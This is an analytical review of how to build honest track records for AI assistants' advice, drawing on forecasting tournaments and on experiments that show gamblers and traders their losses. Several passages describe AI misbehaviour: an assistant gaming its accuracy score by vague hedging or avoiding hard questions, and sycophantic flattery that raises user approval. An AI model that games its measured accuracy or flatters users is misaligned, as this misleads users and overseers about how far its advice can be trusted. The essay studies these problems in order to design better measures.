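The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honesty about uncertainty. If the assistant believes that a rash has a 70% chance of clearing, stating 70% gives it an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% would raise that to 0.25.

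Grading an assistant on plain accuracy gives it no reason to commit to an answer. For example, it could write that a fault may be in the pump but could also be a blocked hose, and a generous grader would mark this correct whichever turned out to be the cause. A company can prevent this by requiring the assistant to give a probability, or by counting vague answers separately.

The assistant could also improve its figure by avoiding hard questions. The assistant in the earlier example was right on 95% of routine questions and 57.5% of hard ones, so it scores 80% on a set of 60 routine and 40 hard questions. If it declined half of the hard ones, it would score 68.5 out of 80, or almost 86%, without giving better answers. The Brier score doesn't prevent this, because an adviser who forecasts only near-certainties will score close to the ideal of zero. Declining may still be good for the user,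 as when the assistant sends a difficult tax question to an accountant. The record should therefore report how often the assistant declined, without treating every refusal as a failure.

### Forecasting as the best case

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks AI bots and professional forecasters questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

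The points come from the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. Like the Brier score, they reward forecasters for giving their honest probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the gap is roughly 20 points when the professionals give 73% to something that happens and the bots give it 60%. A gap of 0.26 points is like the difference between 60.2% and 60%.

These results are credible because Metaculus fixes the wording of each question and what counts as success before anyone answers. The result later comes from a public source, whether or not a forecaster would want to report it. Both teams answer the same questions, so neither can gain by choosing easy ones. In the spring round, Metaculus picked the best bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky streak couldn't both earn a bot its place on the team and raise the team's score. Metaculus annulled 30 of that round's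 327 questions, so about 9% had no usable outcome, whereas the buyer's decision was missing from all of Tannenbaum's conversations.

Even here, a record can mislead if it leaves out how the company chose its cases. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the best ten are a poor guide to how a typical bot performs. The comparison data can also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that its comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, relies on predictions last collected from them in 2024.

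Career advice has almost none of these safeguards. If the woman asks whether to take a job in another city, there is no set date when the answer will be known and no public source to check it against. She also can't see how the choice she didn't make would have turned out. The advice may even affect the outcome, because encouragement could make her try harder in the new job, whereas a forecast of Tesla's deliveries has little effect on how many cars Tesla delivers.

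Relationship advice poses a further problem because the user is often the only witness. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of its relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. If a company scored such advice by whether users followed it or felt pleased, flattery could improve the record even if the partner, who wasn't consulted, was worse off. The company could instead have counsellors grade a sample of the advice, but it should present their grades as professional opinion, separate from the track record.

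### Scoring advisers by topic

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes reliability tracking, a system that would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. Software would collect those statements, sample and date specific claims, and sort them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. A language model would check whether the statements of fact agreed with primary sources, the predictions came true and the speakers kept their promises. Readers could see that somebody was reliable on one topic but overpromised on another.

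Forethought estimates that a meaningful record might need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims, and would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It suggests scoring a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. It also expects people to protect their ratings by making boring claims or deleting embarrassing ones, and proposes tracking both.

The method could work well for AI assistants when their advice rests on checkable facts. If the assistant tells the woman that she can deduct a certain expense from her taxes, a grader can check the tax code the same day, without waiting to see what she does. That avoids many of the gaps left by missing outcomes, but it doesn't show whether she left out an important detail or whether the advice helped her. Unlike public statements, conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders could not build or audit the record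 unless the company or its users gave them access.

The grader's mistakes can also distort the record. If it marks one in ten right answers wrong and one in ten wrong answers right, an assistant that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). A company should have people check a random sample of the grades and publish the grader's error rate beside the record.

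### The privacy cost

To learn how an assistant's advice turned out, a company has to follow users after they close the chat. Iannelli and Ai could connect answers to shopping only because members of a consumer panel had agreed to let the panel record both their AI conversations and the web pages they visited. The records showed only visits, and the researchers note that they would need the stores' order data to learn about purchases. To score health advice in the same way, a company might need medical records.

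Asking people questions is less intrusive than monitoring them, but it still creates sensitive data. When Anthropic interviews users for research, it collects their responses along with account data and details such as timestamps. It may keep an interview for up to five years, though it removes the link to the person's user ID when its research teams read responses directly.

A company can't avoid intruding on users' privacy by relying on volunteers, because people who agree to follow-up may differ from those who refuse. But a pooled record needs perhaps 1,100 outcomes per topic, so the company could limit the intrusion by asking a small random sample of users one question each and keeping only the topic and the result. A precise personal record would require tracking nearly everything that happened to a user.

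### A specimen statement

An honest record could look like the invented one below. It covers a random sample of 3,000 answers in which one model recommended a specific action between July and September 2026. The company published its success criteria in June and asked each user about the outcome after 30 days. Users had given their own best guess before they saw the advice. The record leaves out relationship and career advice and 400 sampled answers that made no clear recommendation.

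| | Repairs | Minor health | Tax | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Outcome unknown | 20% | 30% | 60% | 34% |
| Assistant correct, where known | 85% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 95% interval for that figure | 83–87% | 77–83% | 60–70% | 78–82% |
| Range if all unknown cases were wrong, or all right | 68–88% | 56–86% | 26–86% | 53–87% |
| Users' own guess correct, where known | 50% | 74% | 70% | 62% |

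The overall 80% is slightly too high because the company learned the outcomes of a larger share of repair cases than of other cases, and repairs were the assistant's best topic. Weighting each topic by its share of the 3,000 cases would give 78%.

On repairs, the woman has good reason to follow the assistant unless she is much better at them than most users. Even if the assistant was wrong and the user right in every unknown case, the assistant would still lead by 68% to 60%. Its smaller lead on health could disappear if it did badly in the unknown cases. On tax, users did better than the assistant in the known cases, but 60% of outcomes are missing, so she can't tell from the statement which of the two to trust.

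## Experiments that show gamblers their losses or their odds

Bettors see the result of every bet as it happens, so they learn little from a loss statement except the combined result. In July 2020, before monthly statements became compulsory in Australia, BETA tested whether seeing it makes a difference by having 1,683 online gamblers play a simulated horse-racing game.

### How BETA designed its statements

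BETA wanted the statements to correct several mistakes that keep people betting. Besides selective recall, these included the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win becomes more likely after a run of losses. Another was the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over a result, especially if they chose the horse. Some bettors also believe they are lucky, or that a ritual such as prayer will help them win.

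BETA also hoped to use loss aversion. People react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, so a clear display of losses might discourage them from betting. It might instead make them bet more to win the money back, which researchers call loss-chasing.

The team chose not to teach gamblers about probability, because people in earlier studies had learned more about the odds but gambled no differently. It hoped that if gamblers regularly saw their own results, this would correct their beliefs, perhaps without their noticing.

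BETA drew up six designs and tested them with 24 low-risk gamblers, recording some of their eye movements. Participants' eyes moved back and forth across the columns of wins and losses, which suggested confusion, so the team put the figures in separate boxes. The two final versions were Statement A, which showed betting over time in a graph, and Statement B, which showed it in a table.

BETA also interviewed six high-risk gamblers, who warned that they might avoid looking at a statement that showed losses, or feel compelled to bet more to recover the money. The trial excluded high-risk gamblers, so it could not test whether statements affect them in these ways.

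### A statement after every eight races

Each player received 1,000 lab dollars, a play currency, in eight instalments and could bet up to $15 on each of 64 races. The game picked the horse. After every eight races, a randomly chosen third of the players saw Statement A for at least ten seconds and another third saw Statement B. BETA's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2020) explains that the remaining third had to take a ten-second break, so that time to think could not by itself account for a difference between the groups. All three groups saw the result of every race.

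Over the last 56 races, players without a statement bet $368 on average. Those with the graph bet $340, or 7.6% less, and those with the table bet $350, or 4.9% less. The number of bets hardly changed, at 45 instead of 46, so the difference came mostly from smaller bets.

The evidence for the graph is fairly strong (p = 0.002). The evidence for the table (p = 0.029) is weaker than it looks, because BETA tested only for a fall in betting. A test that also allowed for a rise would give a p-value of about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The $10 gap between the two designs could easily be due to chance.

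BETA reports that the effect grew as people saw more statements, but its evidence is a running total of the money they had bet. If the graph had cut betting by a steady 50 cents a race, the gap between the running totals would still have widened with every race, reaching $28 after 56 races. Although the data are good evidence that the effect lasted to the end of the game, they are poor evidence that it grew.

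When BETA asked players how they had used the statements, 67% said they had looked at how much they had won or lost. Only 28% said they had used them to decide how much or how often to bet. BETA suggests that some people changed their betting without realising it. Alternatively, a minority may have reacted strongly. If only 28% of the players who saw the graph responded to it, each would have had to cut their betting by about 27% to produce the average fall of 7.6%.

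About 72% of players correctly answered all five comprehension questions about the statements, and 91% said they would like to receive such statements in real life, most of them by email. BETA's design later became the template for Australia's compulsory statements.

### Who responded most

BETA concluded that the statements worked particularly well for people at risk of harm. Its figures for the graph version are below.

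| Group | Fall in amount bet | Comparison group | Fall in amount bet | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk gamblers | $43 | No-risk and low-risk gamblers | $18 | 0.24 |
| Held three or four false beliefs about gambling | $43 | Held fewer | $18 | 0.21 |
| Prone to chase losses | $40 | Less prone | $22 | 0.44 |
| Poorer financial literacy | $45 | Better financial literacy | $16 | 0.10 |

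None of the four direct comparisons between the falls in the second and fourth columns is statistically significant. The falls in the second column are all significant and most of those in the fourth are not, but that doesn't establish that the groups differed. Across both statements and six ways of dividing the players, only two of 12 direct comparisons are significant. Players who had bet heavily at the start responded more to the graph, and people on mobile phones responded more to the table than people on computers did.

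BETA had labelled these comparisons exploratory in advance because the trial was too small for them. It also measured false beliefs, loss-chasing and financial literacy after the game, when the statements might already have affected some of the answers. One encouraging result is that players prone to chasing losses did not bet more on average after seeing what they had lost.

### Five versions in a slot-machine game

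The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies research on behaviour to public policy, ran a larger trial with 5,463 UK adults who gamble. They played three rounds of an online slot game with small sums that they had earned by doing a short task. BIT's *How do activity statements impact gambling behaviour?* (2023) compares five randomly chosen groups. One saw no statement, and each of the others saw a different version after every round:

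- a simplified form of BETA's design, which BIT called the baseline;
- an "industry" version modelled on a profit-and-loss tool that the bookmaker SkyBet already offered;
- a version that first asked players to guess how much they had bet, then showed them the guess beside the true amount;
- a version with a link inviting them to set a limit on their deposits.

In the two rounds after the first statement, people who saw any version bet £5.87 on average, 12 pence (2%) less than the £5.99 bet by those who saw none. They staked slightly less on each spin, but the number of spins and time spent playing did not change significantly.

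The effect may be larger than the £5.87 figure implies. BIT's separate figures for men and women average about £5.70, as do its figures for people at different levels of gambling risk. That would make the fall nearly 5%, which is still small.

Players' knowledge of their betting improved more. Those who saw no statement underestimated the total they had bet by £5.06 on average. Seeing a statement after every round reduced that error by 28%, but players still underestimated the total by £3.63.

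Collerton, Johnson and colleagues give the average bet per round in each group in *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report*, a later review of BIT's gambling research.

| Version | Average bet per round | Change from no statement |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | £3.00 | |
| Baseline | £2.82 | −6% |
| Industry | £2.91 | −3% |
| Guess first | £2.95 | −2% |
| Deposit-limit link | £2.79 | −7% |

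Only the baseline and the deposit-limit version reduced betting significantly, and BIT found no real difference between the two. Just 12% of the people who saw the link clicked it, so it probably added little to the statement.

The guess-first version improved people's memory of how much they had bet more than any other version did, but it had the smallest effect on their betting. Part of the memory gain may come from practice, since these players had already guessed the same kind of figure in each round. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a record by how well people remember it. A user who guesses her AI assistant's accuracy before seeing the true figure might also remember that figure better without relying on the assistant any differently.

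Results for the heaviest gamblers are uncertain. Among the 497 people with the highest risk scores, those who saw a statement bet £5.83 and those who saw none bet £5.45. The difference was not significant, and at most about a hundred of these people were in the group without a statement. BIT still recommends further tests because both experts and gamblers had said that a list of losses might cause distress or more betting.

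Collerton and colleagues add that a reduction in betting is not enough to show a reduction in harm. Betting a few pence less per round would do little for someone who is gambling away the rent, and a person who bets small sums for fun may have no reason to cut down.

### Odds in place of a personal record

A gambler could instead learn what happens to players in general. In BIT's *Comprehension of gambling odds* (2022), 5,311 UK adults, four-fifths of them gamblers, read about a slot game before deciding whether to play it. Some saw the industry's usual wording, which gave the average "return to player" as 93%. Others read that players "lose £7 for every £100 bet on average" and that this average covers millions of spins.

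With the usual wording, 27% of people understood that the game pays out about £93 of every £100 bet, compared with 52% with the new wording. The share who chose to play fell from 75% to 68%. Those who played made about the same number of spins at the same average stake, and lost £1.31 each instead of £1.33. If people who declined to play are counted as losing nothing, the average loss fell from about £1.00 to £0.89 per person, almost entirely because fewer people played.

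The clearer wording also led more people to believe, wrongly, that there was a maximum amount they could lose, and slightly fewer realised that they were not guaranteed any wins. Only 14% answered all three comprehension questions correctly, up from 11%.

### The Brazilian experiment

The gap between belief and reality was much wider in *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets* (Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2026), a survey experiment in Brazil. Bettors expected to get back about R$1.75 for every R$1 they staked, compared with a regulatory benchmark of R$0.85.

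The researchers then gave some randomly chosen participants information about returns. *Entrepreneurship at Odds* (2026), their registration of what appears to be the same experiment, describes this information as the return that Brazilian law sets for betting, or the fact that bettors lose money on average. The information was about odds in general, and nobody received a record of their own bets.

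The information lowered people's expected returns by 28% to 37%. But when they said how they would divide a windfall, the share they gave to betting fell by only 2.1 percentage points, or R$21 out of R$1,000. The information did more to stop people from allocating any money to betting than to reduce the amounts among those who still did.

The response may have been small partly because the correction did not go far enough. A fall of 28% to 37% from R$1.75 would leave the average expected return between R$1.10 and R$1.26. Many participants may therefore still have expected to make money, which would give them a reason to bet even if they didn't enjoy it.

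Belleza and colleagues offer another explanation. In their model, people bet for enjoyment as well as money, and bettors in the survey did give both as motives. Suppose a man bets R$100 a month and would pay R$40 for the fun of it. If he expects R$175 back, he thinks he will gain R$75 as well as have fun. If he learns that he will get back R$85 on average, the fun costs him R$15, which is still less than it is worth to him, so he keeps betting the same amount despite the large change in his belief.

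He is still better off knowing the true return. When he expected a profit of R$75, he might have spent it in advance and ended the month R$90 short of his plans on average, because he would have lost R$15 instead of gaining R$75. Now he can budget for the R$15 loss. In the model, more accurate beliefs limit expected losses of wealth in this way, even when they barely reduce betting.

The same could be true of advice. If the woman with the dishwasher learned that her assistant is wrong about 15% of repairs, she might sensibly go on following it, because her own guesses are worse. But she would have reason to keep the receipt for the new pump. A study that measured only how often she followed the assistant would not capture that benefit.

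The model fits the Brazilian results but doesn't prove that enjoyment explains them, since bettors who still expected a profit might have responded just as little. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how many people whose expected return fell below R$1 still wanted to bet.

### What the games leave out

In all three experiments that measured both knowledge and betting, the information changed knowledge more. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because a 28% smaller error in memory has no natural equivalent in pounds staked. Also, for people who enjoy betting, even perfect knowledge might justify only a small change in how much they bet.

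The personal statements and the general odds also affected different decisions. The statements led people to stake less on each bet but hardly changed how many bets they made, whereas the odds mainly discouraged people from betting at all. Perhaps a personal loss prompts caution and a poor average return makes the whole activity look unwise. A simpler explanation is that BIT's players read the odds before they decided whether to play, while people in the statement trials had already started.

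Small stakes make all these results hard to apply to real gambling. BETA gave real winnings to only three players, drawn at random from those who finished, at a rate of one Australian dollar for every 20 lab dollars in their account. An average player who bet 28 lab dollars less therefore protected at most A$1.40, with about a one in 500 chance of receiving it. BETA argues that statements might have a stronger effect when people have lost their own money. But large real losses could also give people more reason to chase them. The Brazilian participants risked nothing, because they only stated how they would use a windfall.

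The timing of the statements was artificial too. Players read each statement moments after the bets it described, and in BETA's trial they went straight back to the races. A bookmaker's customer may read an email about bets he placed four weeks ago and not bet again for days. He has probably forgotten more of his losses than the players had, so the statement could correct a larger error, but he could also forget it before his next bet.

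Finally, the experiments showed the information to every participant. In an earlier Australian survey that BETA cites, about a quarter of online bettors had access to regular statements, but fewer than one in ten had used them. If 40% of customers read their statements and responded as BETA's players did to the graph, average betting would fall by about 3%, not 7.6%. Similarly, Collerton and colleagues report that when BIT sent messages through a British bank's app to encourage people to use tools for controlling their gambling, customers engaged with the messages but did not change their behaviour.

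Results outside the laboratory have been less consistent. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) reports that field experiments on telling gamblers their odds have had mixed results. *Use and impact of government-mandated activity statements for online gambling in Australia* finds no significant change in betting around the time the statements went out.

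## Evidence from real betting and trading accounts

A statement of past losses can correct a bettor's mistaken memory, but it may help much less if he remembers his losses well and still expects to win next month.

### What bettors misjudge

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, followed 444 frequent American sports bettors who had linked their betting accounts to the research. The median participant bet $153 a week. On average, participants expected to break even over the next 30 days but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar they bet. At that rate, a person who bets $153 a week loses about $600 a year.

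Bettors who put a larger share of their money on parlays, which are bets that pay out only if several predictions all come true, overestimated their returns by about 18 cents per dollar more than other bettors did.

Poor memory doesn't explain these forecasts. When Brown and colleagues asked participants how they had done earlier in the year, they remembered doing worse, on average, than they had. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of them their true past returns. People who had done better than they remembered raised their forecasts, and people who had done worse lowered them, by about 0.09 cents for each cent of difference. Average overoptimism did not fall, because the average bettor had not done worse than they remembered. The record didn't help the most overoptimistic bettors in particular either, since their memories were no rosier than other people's.

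Brown and colleagues suggest that bettors may blame their losses on bad luck and credit their wins to skill. Users of an AI assistant could make similar excuses. A woman who knows that her assistant got seven of 20 tax questions wrong might still trust its next answer if she blames the mistakes on how she worded the questions. She might be right, so her excuse is harder to dismiss than the bettor's.

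Bettors could bet a good deal less if they expected lower returns. Paying participants 2 cents for each dollar they didn't bet cut their betting by 34%. When Brown and colleagues asked how people would react to learning that their returns were 2 cents per dollar worse than they had thought, the answers implied a fall about half as large. These were only predictions, but they suggest that bettors care about their returns and that the record failed because it didn't change what they expected.

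The participants were mostly male graduates. When Brown and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble weekly sports bettors in general, the average forecast error grew by about half.

Other gamblers remember less accurately. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2023) compared what 639 customers of a European online casino thought they had deposited in the past 30 days with what they had actually deposited. The median estimate, €230, was close to the median deposit, €226, but a quarter of the estimates were at least 88% too high and another quarter were at least 37% too low. Heavy depositors were more likely to guess too low; 56% of the top tenth did, compared with 15% of the bottom tenth.

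The study may overstate how well gamblers remember. Auer and colleagues left out 870 estimates of zero, more than half of the original total, although every customer in the data had made a deposit that month. Many of the customers who answered zero probably clicked through without trying, but some may have forgotten.

Deposits are also easier to remember than losses, because a customer might make three deposits of €50 and then place hundreds of bets. In an earlier study that Auer and colleagues describe, only 4% of 514 Australian sports bettors estimated their net result to within 10%, and 65% underestimated their losses.

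Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what counts as spending. In another study, researchers told gamblers about a person who set out with $120, won $60, lost $100 and went home. Most said this person had spent $40, the net loss, but 17% said $120. A gambler who was thinking of $120 and then read "you spent $40" on a statement might wrongly conclude that he had overestimated his losses.

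Auer and colleagues also looked at what happened after customers saw their true deposits. Among customers who had guessed too low, median deposits fell from €411 in the month before to €111 in the month after. But the median also fell, from €120 to €35, among customers who had guessed exactly right and so learned nothing new, which suggests that learning the true figure may not explain the drop. All of them had chosen to visit a page for checking their gambling, perhaps because they already meant to cut down. Everyone in the data had also made a deposit in the month before, and some would have made none in the next month anyway.

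### Messages to Norwegian gamblers

A comparison group can show how much gambling would have fallen without a record. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) describe an experiment at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-run gambling company. They randomly selected 17,452 customers who had lost money in the past month and divided them into six groups.

Customers in four of the groups could see their losses for the previous month and a chart of their losses over six months. Some of them also received a recommendation to use tools such as spending limits, a comparison with the average customer's loss of about 400 kroner a month, or both. A fifth group received only the recommendation, and the control group received nothing.

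Of the customers selected, 5,528 took part. In the week after they read the message, their gambling fell by a median of 42% from the week before, measured by the amount they could expect to lose on their bets. The median fall in the control group was 36%, so most of the fall was not due to the messages. The percentage change can be calculated only for people who gambled in the earlier week, and many customers play just a few days a month, so they often don't play the following week.

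The messages may not have caused even the remaining six percentage points. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but Auer and Griffiths compared only the people who read a message with control customers who received none. People who agree to look at their losses may already be more inclined to cut down. A fairer test would have compared everyone in the five message groups, including those who ignored the message, with everyone in the control group.

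It is also unclear whether the loss figures made any difference, because customers who saw their own losses did not cut back significantly more than those who received only the recommendation. Over 30 days, the amount wagered tended to rise in all five message groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that customers react briefly to being contacted, and even weaker evidence that seeing their losses affects them.

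Auer and Griffiths (2017), in *Cognitive Dissonance, Personalized Feedback, and Online Gambling Behavior*, asked customers whether their losses had surprised them. The paper draws on the same pool of customers from April 2015 and quotes the same message, so it appears to analyse the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation. Of the 11,829 customers who could see their record, 4,045 (34%) opened it.

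| Loss compared with what the customer expected | Share of those who opened the record | Median change in gambling the next week |
|---|---|---|
| More than expected | 31% | −35% |
| About as expected | 63% | −44% |
| Less than expected | 6% | −56% |

Auer and Griffiths had predicted that people who had lost more than they expected would cut back most, but those people cut back least. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort customers into six types and argued that the types explained this result. The largest type was occasional lottery and scratchcard players, who mostly weren't surprised by their losses. Their gambling fell by 69%, probably because they seldom play two weeks in a row.

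That is a sensible explanation for the large fall among unsurprised customers, but the researchers found it only after their prediction had failed. It also doesn't show that an unpleasant surprise made anyone gamble less. The data can't establish whether one did without a comparison group of similar customers who never saw their losses.

### When the record is better than expected

The results of a Canadian study were closer to what Auer and Griffiths had predicted. Wohl, Davis and Hollingshead (2017) asked 649 casino customers how much they had won or lost over three months, then told them the true figure. According to Auer and colleagues, people who had underestimated their losses spent less over the next three months, although they didn't think their spending had fallen.

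People who had overestimated their losses went on to bet more and lose more, according to *Use and impact of government-mandated activity statements for online gambling in Australia*, a 2025 study by Sally Gainsbury, Dilushi Chandrakumar and Rob Heirene that also reviews earlier research.

Any honest record is good news for people who had feared worse. Suppose two customers each lost $300, but one remembers losing $100 and the other $600. After seeing a statement showing the true figure, the first might bet $50 less next month and the second $50 more. Average betting would not change, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the statement had no effect.

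A regulator that wanted people to gamble less could send statements only to customers who underestimate their losses. Every statement would be accurate, but customers who worked out the policy would see getting a statement as a warning and not getting one as reassurance. Conversely, an AI company could show its record only to users who underrate its assistant. It could defend every figure, but the users who most needed a warning would not get one.

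The Canadian result also suggests a better way to test a record of advice. Researchers should ask users how accurate they think the assistant is before showing them its record, then report separately on those who guessed too high and those who guessed too low. If the record works, the first group should rely on the assistant less and the second group more.

The finding is uncertain, though, because only 31% of the original participants completed the follow-up survey, and all of them belonged to a loyalty scheme. The pattern could also arise without any feedback. A customer who usually loses $600 in three months might lose only $300 in a quiet quarter, guess $600 out of habit, and then return to his usual betting. It would look as if learning that he had lost less than he thought had encouraged him to bet more. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group that also estimated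 its losses but never saw the true figures.

### Australia's compulsory statements

Gainsbury and her co-authors studied the monthly statements that Australian bookmakers must send. In January 2024 they invited 24,829 customers of two betting sites to take a survey, and obtained six months of account data for all of them. The sites belonged to the same company and had about 16% of the Australian market. The researchers invited all 4,829 eligible customers whom the company's system had flagged as at risk, and 20,000 others chosen at random. They weighted the survey answers to correct for the overrepresentation of at-risk customers.

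The final sample had 1,647 people, 6.6% of those invited. Of the respondents, 57.2% said they opened their statements at least sometimes, including 20.3% who said they always did, and 23.1% said they never did. Bookmakers couldn't check these answers because customers could read a statement without logging in under the rules.

The true share who open statements is probably lower than 57.2%. Gainsbury and colleagues recruited people by email, with a text reminder, and people who answer a bookmaker's survey email are probably also more likely to open its statements. They report that respondents resembled non-respondents in their demographics and gambling, but this doesn't show that the two groups were equally likely to open statements.

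Among people who had opened a statement and answered a question about its effect, 17.6% said it had reduced their gambling, 0.8% said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Because of a survey error, the 351 people who always opened their statements, about 26% of all those who opened them, never saw this question. The share reporting a reduction would be 13% if none of them had cut back and 39% if all of them had. The true figure is probably above 17.6%, because among people who saw the question, those who read their statements more often were more likely to report a reduction. That doesn't prove that reading helped, as people who are trying to cut down may also read more.

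The account data are less encouraging. People who read their statements more often, or who had received one more recently, were no better at recalling how much they had bet or lost in the past 30 days. In BIT's slot-machine trial, by contrast, statements clearly improved players' knowledge. One possible reason is that many Australians bet with several bookmakers. Someone who loses $100 with one and $200 with another gets separate statements, and may remember the $300 total better than either loss.

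The researchers looked for changes in betting using an interrupted time series, which checks whether behaviour jumps or its trend changes after a known date. They studied four mailings, from September to December 2023, and 9,570 customers who had bet at least once in every month from August to November. They calculated the median number of bets and the median deposit for each day, adjusting for weekends, common paydays and the Melbourne Cup, a major horse race. Neither figure changed significantly after any mailing, even when the analysis allowed for a delay of one or two days.

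This is good evidence that a routine statement doesn't produce a large, immediate fall in betting by regular customers. It is much weaker evidence that statements have no effect, for several reasons:

- The statements had been compulsory since July 2022. If they had lowered betting by 5% straight away and kept it there, the level would already have been lower by September 2023, and there would be no new drop to find. The researchers had no account data from before July 2022.
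- A customer who read the September statement and stopped betting before October would not appear in the analysis, because it included only people who bet in all four months. The strongest responses were therefore the easiest to miss.
- A median can hide changes among a minority. About 10% of all respondents both saw the question about effects and reported a reduction. If 10% of customers halved their betting and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by about 5%, but the median might hardly move.
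- The researchers treated a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005. That strict threshold guards against false alarms, but it makes small real effects harder to detect.

The self-reports could also be wrong. People might credit the statement with a reduction they would have made anyway, or say it helped because that seems like the responsible answer. The Canadian gamblers made the opposite mistake, spending less without noticing. A survey can therefore overstate or understate the effect, and these account data can't show which happened in Australia.

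The International Center for Responsible Gaming awarded the research grant, with funding from the casino company Bally's, and the bookmaker Entain supplied the data. Neither organisation took part in the analysis or saw the survey answers.

### Avoiding bad news and chasing losses

People sometimes avoid information they expect to be unpleasant, which psychologists call the ostrich effect. Gainsbury and her colleagues found that high-risk gamblers opened their statements less often than other customers. But among people who did open them, those with moderate or high risk scores were more likely to say they had cut back. The people who would benefit most from a statement may therefore be the least likely to open one.

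*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies and found mixed evidence on personal feedback, which few gamblers chose to receive. In one study, people who showed signs of a gambling problem were more likely than others to leave a feedback scheme. Another found that people with gambling problems could become very distressed when they learned how much they had lost.

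Distress could lead some people to chase their losses. The Australian data show little sign of this, as only 0.8% of respondents said that statements had increased their gambling. In a separate analysis of 658 customers with moderate or high risk scores, the number of daily bets fell after the November mailing. Deposits began to decline after the October mailing but began to rise again after November's. The researchers ran many such tests without correcting for their number, so these changes may well be due to chance. If a few customers bet much more after reading a statement, the medians would probably not show it.

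The most encouraging study in the review avoided the problem of people opting out. Researchers took a random sample from the top 5% of spenders at a Norwegian gambling operator and assigned each person to receive a phone call about their gambling, a letter, or no contact. Those who received feedback reduced their gambling more than those who didn't, after both three months and a year. A later analysis suggested that letters worked better for heavy lottery players, and calls for heavy casino and sports gamblers.

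A phone call about someone's gambling is a much stronger intervention than an emailed table, because the caller can explain the figures, answer objections and suggest what to do next. Any of these might account for the effect. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant would be to mention its record when a user asks a relevant question, for example by telling someone who asks about tax that a third of its past tax answers were wrong. A user who never opens a monthly email would still see that warning.

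### Records for traders and savers

Some financial firms must publish a record of how their customers did as a group. A contract for difference, or CFD, is a bet with a broker on the price of an asset, such as a currency or a share, that the customer never owns. The broker pays the customer the difference if the price moves as the customer bet, and the customer pays the broker if it moves the other way. Most customers also use leverage, betting on a larger sum than they deposit. With 30-to-1 leverage, a deposit of €1,000 controls a position of €30,000, so a 1% move against the customer loses €300, or 30% of the deposit.

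The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, introduced a standard warning for these products in August 2018. National regulators replaced its temporary measure with permanent versions in 2019. Each broker must state what percentage of its own retail accounts lost money over the past 12 months, after costs, and update the figure every three months. When the authority proposed the rule, it reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money.

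The warning resembles an AI company's error rate across all users. The warning covers every retail account over a fixed period, so a broker can't pick out its successful customers. But it counts an account that lost €5 the same as one that lost €50,000, and each customer can still believe she is among the minority who win. The American bettors kept expecting to break even after they saw their own results, so other people's results probably wouldn't persuade everyone.

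The effect of the warning on traders is hard to isolate. On the same day, the authority also capped leverage, banned bonuses for trading and required brokers to limit customers' losses to the money in their accounts. Any of these rules might have caused a later fall in trading. A broker could test the warning by showing the percentage more prominently to randomly chosen customers and comparing their trading with that of other customers.

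The evidence is clearer that the period a record covers can change behaviour. The economist Maya Shaton studied a rule in Israel that barred retirement funds from displaying returns for periods of less than 12 months. Savers could still look up the monthly results. After the rule took effect, they moved their money less in response to the latest month's returns, traded less overall and put more into riskier funds.

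A likely reason is that losses are more common over short periods. Suppose a fund gains 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. If its monthly returns are independent and follow a bell curve, it will lose money in about 45% of months but only 34% of years. A saver who dislikes losses will find the same fund more alarming if she sees monthly results instead of yearly ones.

Over a short period, a losing bettor can appear to be winning. Brown and colleagues estimate that chance alone typically gave a bettor's 30-day return a standard deviation of about 30 cents per dollar. On the same simple assumptions, someone who loses 7.5 cents per dollar on average would still make a profit in about 40% of months, but in only 19% of years. A monthly statement could therefore mislead a losing bettor even if every figure in it were correct. Australia's six-month graph should reduce this problem,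 though the same bettor would still be ahead in about 27% of six-month periods.

A weekly record of an assistant's accuracy would fluctuate in the same way, and users might stop using the assistant after an unlucky week or trust it too much after a lucky one.

### Why effects look smaller outside the laboratory

Unlike the players in the simulated trials, many real customers never look at their figures, and many who do look learn little. Of the 11,829 Norwegian customers who could see their record, only 1,236 (about 10%) opened it and found that they had lost more than they expected. If each of them had cut their gambling by 20% and no one else had changed, total gambling would have fallen by roughly 2%, or somewhat more because these customers gambled more than average.

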